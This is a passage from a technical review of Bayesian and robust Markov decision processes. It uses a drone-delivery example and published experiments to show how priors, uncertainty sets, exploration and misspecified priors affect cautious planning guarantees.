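The researchers compared these intervals with distribution-free ones, single estimates and the standard learning algorithm UCRL2. They used six test problems, including a 10 × 10 grid with traps and a choice among 99 gambles, and ran each experiment 100 times. The new intervals reached an optimal policy first in every problem, although the distribution-free ones did about equally well in two. In a problem with a chain of 30 states, early errors led all three interval methods to choose bad actions for a time. All recovered, but UCRL2 took much longer. Only the distribution-free intervals have a stated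 probability of containing the truth, so a worst case over the new ones isn't a percentile guarantee.

The surveillance planner in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* uses two thresholds to shrink its set of threat types at each location. It drops every type whose posterior probability is below the lower one, and if the likeliest type exceeds the much higher one, it keeps only that type. In the main test, an aircraft moved between 12 locations, each with one of three threat types, and chose among four ways of sensing. The averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps were:

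| Planner | Observation reward | Times exposed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking set | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Likeliest type only | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Fixed set | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The planner with the fixed set always chose the sensing action that was safest when the type was unknown. Yet the enemy detected it more than twice as often as the planner with the shrinking set, which learned the safer action for each type. Shrinking the set also cut the time for a run from 94 seconds to 64. With less regular threat models, the planner with the shrinking set again had the highest total reward, 4,417, compared with −154 for the planner that used the most likely type and −1,998 for the one with the fixed set.

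These results provide little evidence about uncertain transitions, because the threat type affected only the rewards and observations in the tests. The true type was also always on the list, and the planner knew exactly how each type behaved. The comparison also left out a planner that averages over the posterior, which would have shown whether planning for the worst case was needed. The priors in this study and the previous one were deliberately vague, so both show that data reduced caution, but not how much expert opinion would add.

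### Caution that blocks learning

A cautious policy may never gather the evidence that would justify less caution. Suppose a drone has 1,000 parcels to deliver. The old route succeeds with probability 0.93. An expert thinks a new route's success probability is either 0.99, with 90% likelihood, or 0.70, with 10% likelihood. The success probability that can be guaranteed with 95% confidence on the new route is therefore 0.70, so the drone flies the old one. Flights on the old route provide no evidence about the new one, so the planner makes the same choice for every parcel. Three successful flights on the new route would cut the chance that its success probability is 0.70 from 10% to 3.8%, which would raise its 95% guarantee to 0.99.

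The planner can escape this trap by judging a whole plan, including what it will learn. For example, she could send 20 parcels by the new route, continue with it if at least 18 arrive, and otherwise go back to the old route for good. The expected deliveries are:

| Plan | New route good | New route bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always old route | 930 | 930 | 930 |
| Always new route | 990 | 700 | 961 |
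| Trial of 20 flights | 990 | 917 | 983 |

The trial lowers the guarantee by only 13 parcels and raises the average by 53. Under Hodges and Lehmann's rule, the planner would choose it over the other two plans if she were willing to give up 13 parcels in the worst case. She could also lose less from the trial by using it for socks and keeping blood on the old route.

Suilen and colleagues avoid the trap by using two policies. They collect data with an optimistic policy, computed for the best transition function in the set, and use the data to compute a robust policy for actual use. Actions with wide intervals score well under the optimistic assumption, so the first policy tries them. This works in a simulator or on a test site, where mistakes do little harm, but not if every flight carries a patient's blood.

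If learning and use can't be separated, the planner can add an exploration bonus to the robust values. Derman and colleagues build L1 balls around the posterior mean, as Petrik and Russell do. The balls move as data arrive, but their radius stays fixed because recomputing it would be too slow. The method also computes an upper bound w on the posterior variance of each action's robust value Q, and chooses the action that maximises

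Q + ζ√w,

where ζ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each action. An action with little data has a large w, so it sometimes wins by chance and the planner learns about it.

For larger problems, they use a neural network that keeps the uncertainty set fixed and adds only the bonus. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover crossing a 10 × 10 grid, where each move towards the goal could end the trip in failure. The true probability of failure in training was 0.005, but the uncertainty set contained 15 values drawn between 0 and 1. If the draws are uniform, the largest is about 0.94 on average, so planning for the worst case means planning for almost immediate failure. The ordinary robust network never reached the goal in 100 test episodes, even at 0.005. The network with the bonus reached it even when the probability of failure rose to 0.2. A network that explored similarly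 but didn't guard against the worst case also did well at 0.005, but above 0.2 it earned less reward than the ordinary robust network, which stayed away from the goal. Because the set never changed, the improvement came from exploration rather than from better beliefs.

A bonus of this kind is largest when the planner has little data, which is also when a mistaken model is most dangerous. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* therefore starts with caution and moves gradually towards exploration. It uses one posterior quantile α in the Bellman equation for both purposes. With plenty of data, taking the α-quantile shifts the expected value of the next state by about

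z_α σ / √n

on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, n the number of visits to the state-action pair, and z_α the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The shift is a penalty when α is below 0.5 and a bonus when it is above. A fixed low quantile therefore becomes less cautious by itself wherever visits accumulate. For pairs that the policy avoids, n doesn't grow and the penalty stays.

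The method replaces the fixed quantile with a schedule:

α = max{ α₀, 1 − b r log(2k)/√k }

Here k is the number of the planning round, r is the pair's visits divided by the average over all pairs, b sets the sensitivity and α₀ is the lowest quantile allowed. With b = 1, a pair with an average number of visits uses quantile α₀ in round 4, 0.47 in round 100 and 0.76 in round 1,000. A pair with a tenth of the average visits uses 0.95 in round 100, so the planner favors policies that visit it. A round ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.95 the planner updates and solves again about every 20 steps.

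In versions of RiverSwim with 6 and 10 states, the swimmer starts near a small reward and must swim upstream to reach a much larger one. Over 100 runs of the 6-state version, a fixed quantile of 0.1 kept the swimmer near the start. In the 10-state version, fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all had this effect, and total losses grew in proportion to time. Since 0.5 is close to neutral, removing the caution was not enough, and the swimmer also needed an incentive to explore. The schedule provided this incentive, and the swimmer reached the large reward sooner than with posterior sampling, a standard method that draws one transition function from the posterior in each round and plans as if it were true.

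Caution helped in the second test, where an agent crossed a 4 × 4 grid. A shortcut led into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, and each attempt to leave the hole succeeded with probability 0.2. All the quantile methods lost less than posterior sampling. A fixed quantile of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3. The schedule generally had the best 90% guarantee under the current posterior. Its total loss, averaged over the prior, has a theoretical upper bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero. But once α exceeds 0.5, the computed value is optimistic by design and no longer serves as a guarantee.

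### Sets that shrink too fast

A planner can also become less cautious too soon. The surveillance method never restores a type it has dropped, even if later observations make that type plausible again. According to the study, the set may shrink to the wrong type and bias the policy.

The same rule would be dangerous for the drone. Suppose the planner drops any weather with a posterior probability below 0.5%. One reading without a gust lowers the storm's probability to 0.12%, so she drops it. If the next three readings all show gusts, the probability rises to 10.2%, which is high enough to make the long route better even on average. But the storm is no longer in the set, so she still takes the short route and promises 0.95. Rebuilding the set from the full posterior after every reading avoids this problem with almost no extra computation. Epstein and Schneider's repeated test also allows a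 rejected theory to return.

Keeping only the most likely type adds a risk that grows with the number of locations. If the planner does this once a type's probability reaches 95%, it has up to a 5% chance of choosing the wrong type at each location. Across 12 independent locations, the chance of at least one wrong choice could be as high as 46%.

Double counting also makes the planner overconfident. If two sensors at the depot detect the same gust and she counts it twice, the storm's probability rises to 20% instead of 6.25%. Counting the same quiet spell twice would make her too confident that there is no storm.

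### When the world changes

A Bayesian update for static uncertainty gives old and new observations equal weight, so if the world changes, a long record slows the planner's response. Suppose the drone's sensor has 20 readings without a gust, and then a storm arrives and every new reading shows a gust. The posterior first moves to wind, because a mixture of quiet and gusty readings is more likely in steady wind than in a storm. The storm's probability rises above 1% again only after 51 gusts in a row.

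To remedy this, Suilen and colleagues cap the prior's strength. When an interval is based on 10,000 observations, 100 new ones move it only 1% of the way towards the new frequency. With a cap of 200, they move it a third of the way. The exploration policy also sometimes takes random actions, so it returns to places where something may have changed. However, the intervals converge more slowly when the world stays the same.

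Derman and colleagues ran two tests in which the environment changed. In the first, a small problem, one action always earned 0.14, while three others earned either 1 or 0. The researchers set the probability of earning 1 to 0.001, then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The fixed robust policy always took the safe action, so it earned less than a fifth of what was available when the probability was 0.8 or 0.9. Their learner earned more overall than one that explored without robust values. In the second test, networks balanced a pole on a cart, and the researchers lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25 after training had settled. The network with the exploration bonus had learned more slowly at first, but after the change it recovered and reached the maximum reward, while the ordinary robust network never returned to its earlier level.

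If the planner has a finite list of models, she can allow for changes in the weather when she updates her beliefs. Suppose she assumes a 1% chance, before each reading, that the weather is drawn afresh from the forecaster's prior. She then mixes 99% of her current beliefs with 1% of the prior before each update. After the same 20 quiet readings, three gusts are now enough to raise the storm's probability to about 6.6%, so the drone takes the long route under the 99% guarantee. The 1% is another judgement, and the planner discards useful evidence if it is too high and reacts late if it is too low.

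## Testing a policy when the prior may be wrong

The planner also has to guess the 1% chance of a change in the weather, and every guarantee so far depends on guesses of this kind. A 99% credible region is only as reliable as its prior. A scenario certificate needs no prior, but Schnitzer and colleagues define its violation risk under the distribution the environments were sampled from, so the certificate doesn't cover next year's weather if that follows a different distribution.

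### Three kinds of error

A prior can list the right models and give them the wrong weights. Suppose storms come on 3% of days instead of 1%, and calm days are correspondingly rarer. The short route's 99% guarantee of 0.95 fails whenever there is a storm, so it fails three times as often as the planner promised. But her choice of route may still be right. If s is the probability of a storm and the probability of wind stays at 0.09, the mean success rates are

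short route: 0.9864 − 0.69s, long route: 0.9291 − 0.13s.

The two are equal at s = 0.102, so a planner who goes by the mean still picks the right route.

A prior can also leave out the true model. Suppose ice brings down nine drones in ten on the short route, but the forecaster's list doesn't include icing, and the air is so still that the depot's sensor rarely records a gust. After 20 readings without a gust, the planner is more than 99.999% sure that the weather is calm and promises a success rate of 0.99, when the true rate is 0.10. More readings without a gust make her surer. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes steady states in which such a planner believes only in the listed models that best fit the data her own actions produce. Her policy is optimal given those beliefs, so she sees no reason to change it.

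The third error is false independence, where the prior is right about each state separately but wrong about how the states depend on each other. In the earlier example of a ten-leg flight in an unchanging east or west wind, a prior that treats the legs as independent gives the correct odds of a headwind on each leg. But the resulting promise fails half the time, when it should fail at most 10% of the time.

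### How much the violation risk can grow

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For distributions over a list of models, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in each model's probability. Moving 0.02 of the total probability from calm to storm gives a distance of 0.02.

A policy's violation risk can grow by at most this distance. Let μ be the assumed distribution and ν the true one, and let B be the set of transition functions under which the policy returns less than it promised. Then

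ν(B) − μ(B) = Σ over P in B of [ν(P) − μ(P)] ≤ Σ over P with ν(P) > μ(P) of [ν(P) − μ(P)] = TV(μ, ν).

The inequality holds because the second sum keeps every positive term and drops every negative one. The last step holds because the increases and decreases in weight must balance, so the increases make up half of the total change.

For the drone, the bound is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, which equals the true failure rate. The bound also covers models missing from the list, because leaving out a 2% chance of icing puts the prior at least 0.02 from the true distribution. Wrongly assuming independence can make this distance very large. For the ten-leg flight it is 0.998, even though the odds on every leg are correct, so the bound is uninformative.

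*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same argument to the false alarms of a detector for AI-written text. It notes that the inequality holds even if the distance is unknown, but a numerical guarantee requires a justified upper limit on the distance, which a small sample from the new conditions cannot provide without further assumptions.

If the planner does have a limit, she can build it into a scenario certificate. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) extends scenario bounds to cases where the true distribution may be anywhere in a set around the sampling distribution. If the planner certifies a stricter risk level under the sampling distribution, the level she wants holds for every distribution in the set. For a total risk of 1% and an allowed distance of 0.005, she must certify a risk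 of 0.5%, which takes 919 sampled environments instead of 459. For this total risk, no number of samples is enough if the allowed distance is 0.01 or more.

The total variation bound can overstate the risk of rare failures. Suppose the guarantee fails 1% of the time under the prior, but wind and storms are both twice as common as the forecaster thinks. The total variation distance is 0.10, so the bound allows a failure rate of 11%. If no model is more than k times as likely as it is under the prior, the risk can grow by at most a factor of k, which gives the correct 2%. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses several bounds of this sort to carry a guarantee from one prior to another. Unlike the total variation bound, bounds on the ratio require the prior to include every model that can occur.

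A policy's mean return is less sensitive to errors in the prior than its percentiles are. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the mean changes by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a study of classifiers, adds that the choice that looks best under the wrong distribution is worse than the truly best one by at most twice this distance. The actual loss is often much smaller. If storms come on 12% of days, the distance is 0.11 and the bound allows a loss of 0.22, but a planner who stays on the short route loses only 0.01. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) states that errors in the probabilities of improbable events often have little effect on a decision analysis. This holds for the drone's mean return but not for the 99% guarantee, which depends entirely on an improbable event.

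### Wrong priors in policies that learn

The bound on violation risk also holds for a policy that updates its beliefs while it runs, because such a policy is still a fixed rule from histories to actions. But the bound doesn't cover new guarantees the planner makes while the policy runs, because data can magnify an error in the prior before correcting it. For example, suppose the forecaster's prior gives storms a 1% chance and another prior gives them 3%. After one gust, these rise to 6% and 17%, and the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.11. A planner who maximises the mean now stays on the short route under the forecaster's prior but switches under the other.

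Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure what a wrong prior costs a learner in total reward. Their main case is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, in problems where the learner repeatedly chooses among the same actions. Over H steps, the wrong prior changes the expected total by at most

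2H² × TV × B,

where B is the largest possible difference in mean reward between two actions. The square appears because the prior can change the action at any step, and a changed action can affect all the steps after it. With a distance of 0.02 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 4 out of a possible 10 over ten steps. Over 25 steps it is the whole 25. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, no better bound holds for every prior. Over a very long run, it is enough that the prior gives the truth some probability, but a planner with ten flights may not have time to recover.

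Some learners can change their behaviour completely after a tiny change in the prior. One example is a learner that takes an action whenever its prior gives any probability to a world where that action is best. Percentile planners have a milder version of this problem.

### Four tests

A planner can check a policy in this order, starting with the cheapest test:

1. Vary the prior and find where the choice changes.
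2. Check how often the promise holds on simulated data, and then on data she has held back.
3. Once the policy is in use, compare promised with realised returns.
4. Whatever the other tests show, report the unweighted worst case beside the result.

Varying the prior takes little computation for a short list of policies, because each policy's return under each model stays the same and only the weights change. If the chance of a storm varies at the expense of calm, the drone's choice changes at these points:

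| Criterion | Choice at 0.01 | Storm probability at which it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Short | 0.102 |
| 95% guarantee | Short | just above 0.05 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Short | 0.017 |
| Entropic, c = 5 | Short | 0.011 |
| 99% guarantee | Short | just above 0.01 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Long | below 0.006 |
| Worst case | Long | only at 0 |

The two forecasters behind this prior said 0.5% and 1.5%. Their disagreement determines the route for a planner who uses the 99% guarantee, but doesn't matter to one who uses the mean.

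Changing one weight at a time can miss a damaging combination, so the planner can instead look for the smallest change of any kind that alters the choice. When she compares the routes by their mean, the most damaging change moves probability from calm to storm, and the short route remains better as long as the weights are off by no more than 0.092 in total variation distance. If she also allows for an unlisted kind of weather in which the short route always fails and the long one always succeeds, the margin falls to 0.049. The test does not establish whether the prior is actually wrong.

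For the coverage test, she draws a transition function from the prior, simulates data from it, computes the policy and its guaranteed return, and compares that guarantee with the policy's true return. Repeating this many times will expose programming errors, too few posterior samples and sets that are larger than necessary, but not a wrong prior, because the true transition functions were drawn from that prior. Published experiments often share this limitation. In Yu and Xu's path-planning test, an agent crosses a maze where some squares may send it back to the start. The chance of this is usually about 0.1, but with probability λ it is about 0.2. Their method did best for almost every λ, but they gave it the correct λ each time.

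She should therefore repeat the simulation with true transition functions that are unlikely under the prior. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) compared several learning algorithms under reasonable priors and under a misleading one, a uniform prior given as much weight as a substantial amount of data, although the true probabilities were not uniform. The misleading prior reversed the ranking, so the algorithm that had done best with reasonable priors did worst.

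*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) tested a trained system that chooses experiments to locate a hidden source. Even when the system was given priors that put zero probability on the region containing the source, its experiments did not become sharply less informative. This is encouraging about how the system gathers data, but it doesn't show that a guarantee based on such a prior would hold. According to the paper, testing a few specific shifts does not establish robustness to others.

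The planner should also check coverage under each model separately. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (Ma, Chen and Chen, 2025) distinguishes a posterior guarantee, which holds with the stated probability given the observed data, from a frequentist one, which holds in the stated share of repeated samples from the true distribution. The drone's promise of 0.95 has 99% coverage averaged over the prior, but 100% in calm and wind and zero in a storm.

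Data held back from the planning can reveal wrong weights, and also a false assumption of independence if she tests whole trips instead of single legs. But rare failures are hard to detect this way. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that detecting a violation rate of v takes a number of samples proportional to 1/v. If storms come on 1% of days, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent days contain none. Telling a 3% rate from a 1% rate takes more days. With 300 days, seven or more storms would be good evidence against a 1% rate, and there is about an 80% chance of seeing that many if the true rate is 3%. A handful of failures is also too few to show reliably how bad failures usually are. She can learn how bad they are by simulating storms on purpose, but this won't show her how often storms come.

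Testing a policy on held-back data from the old conditions cannot show whether those conditions have changed. Schnitzer and colleagues measured violation risks between 0.2% and 0.5% in their six test problems, far below the bounds, but only for environments from the same distribution as the verification set.

Comparing promised with realised returns can catch a change, or a model that nobody listed. If the planner promises a success rate of 0.99 and loses three of the first five drones to ice, either something is wrong or she has seen an event with a probability of about one in 100,000. She should compare returns day by day, because averages can mislead. On the ten-leg flight, the planner who assumes independence expects an average success rate of 0.33. The true average is 0.51, which looks better than she expected even though the rate is only 0.11 on half of the days. The comparison also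 finds a failure only after it has done its damage, and a good record doesn't show how the policy will perform in a storm that has not come yet.

Reporting the worst case requires no probabilities. For the drone, the planner would also report a worst case of 0.30 on the short route and 0.80 on the long one. The operator can then see that the prior is her only reason for accepting 0.30. The worst case does not account for models missing from the list. With a Dirichlet prior, the literal worst case is useless, so the planner should instead report the worst case over a distribution-free set.

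### Worst cases over a set of priors

The planner can also build doubt about the prior into the plan. If M is a set of priors that she considers reasonable, she can

maximise over π the minimum over μ in M of Σ_P μ(P) R(π, P).

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this as the general form of a distributionally robust MDP. The nested confidence sets of Xu and Mannor are one special case, which *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) places between the Bayesian and robust approaches. The mixture of mean and worst case described earlier is another, in which the set consists of altered priors.

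Suppose the drone's operator believes that the chance of a storm is between 0.5% and 3%. The worst prior for both routes is a 3% chance, which gives a mean success rate of 0.966 for the short route and 0.925 for the long one, so she takes the short route. She can restate the promise in the same way, as a success rate of 0.95 that holds with probability at least 97% under every prior in the set.

*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) proposed letting nature choose a learning agent's prior from a set. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea, using regret instead of return because an unrestricted nature could otherwise choose a prior under which all rewards are zero. When the learner chooses between two gambles with unknown odds, nature's worst prior makes the two look alike. With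 16 randomly generated MDPs, a policy built for the worst prior had much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. In larger problems with five states and 1,000 steps, an approximate version of the worst-prior policy was the most robust of three policies across six priors.

When data arrive, the planner has to update every prior in the set. After one gust, the operator's range for the probability of a storm widens from 0.5–3% to 3–17%, and the long route now has the better worst case. If the priors link beliefs about different cases, she should plan for all possible data in advance, for the reason Lim gives.

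### Posterior and likelihood sensitivity

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate two assumptions behind an expected return. One is the posterior over the unknown parameters. The other is the likelihood, which gives the distribution of outcomes for each value of the parameters. The sensitivity to each is the rate at which the expected result worsens as nature starts to move that distribution in the most harmful direction. For a common family of distance measures and small deviations, the worst-case mean is approximately

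E[R] − √(2ε) × SD(R) − √(2δ) × E[SD within a model].

Here ε and δ are the sizes of the deviations that nature may make from the posterior and the likelihood. SD(R) is the standard deviation of the policy's return across models, and the last term averages the spread of outcomes within each model. Their theory covers single decisions, so it applies directly to the drone's choice of route for one parcel:

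| Spread | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Across kinds of weather | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| Within a kind of weather, on average | 0.114 | 0.258 |
| Across, once the weather is certainly calm | 0 | 0 |
| Within, once the weather is certainly calm | 0.099 | 0.255 |

The short route is more exposed to errors in the forecast, while the long route is more exposed to errors in the assumed success rates within each kind of weather. Gust sensor readings reduce only the exposure to forecast errors. As readings accumulate, the posterior narrows to one model, so differences between models no longer affect the worst case. But delivery is uncertain even in calm weather, so a change in the odds within that model still changes the expected result.

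In their pricing example, mean demand at price p is a + bp, with a and b unknown, and daily demand has a standard deviation of 3. The posterior for a is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.75, and the posterior for b is centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. A price of 5 gives the highest expected revenue, 12.50. By their formulas, the posterior sensitivity at that price is about 89 and the likelihood sensitivity about 21. Lowering the price to 4 reduces expected revenue by only 0.50, the posterior sensitivity by 36% and the likelihood sensitivity by 20%. If data revealed a and b exactly, the posterior sensitivity would be zero at any price, but the likelihood sensitivity at a price of 5 would still be about 21.

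Likelihood sensitivity measures how much an error would affect a policy, but not how likely the error is. Even if a long record of flights in calm weather showed that the success rate really is 0.99, the sensitivity would still be 0.099. The planner still has to decide how large an error δ is plausible, and comparing promised with realised returns helps in making that decision.

### Whether the old caution returns

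An obvious objection to using a set of priors is that it brings back the conservatism the prior was supposed to remove. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the set includes, for every MDP, a prior that is certain of that MDP, then the worst regret over priors equals the worst regret over MDPs, so the prior makes no difference. This is because an average of regrets can never exceed the largest of them.

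For the drone, minimising the worst regret over all priors means taking the short route only about one time in nine, which would lose 46 parcels in 1,000 if the forecaster is right. With the range of 0.5–3%, the operator always takes the short route and loses none of those 46. The objection therefore applies to very large sets, and a reasonable set of priors can be much smaller than the set of models. It can exclude a prior that is certain of a storm while still allowing for the possibility of one, and it can have far fewer dimensions. A full transition function can have tens of thousands of entries, but Ma and colleagues let only the weights on a fixed list of distributions vary, so a planner with three models has two free numbers. This approach depends on the list being right.

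This reply is convincing only if evidence supports the small set. Experts are usually overconfident, so the range between two forecasts is probably too narrow. In the drone example, the range can extend to 10% before the choice based on the mean changes, and ten storms in 1,000 independent days make a daily storm probability above about 2% unlikely. Over a new valley with no records, where advisers' estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, planning for the worst case in the set favours the long route. That caution is reasonable because nothing the operator knows rules out frequent storms.
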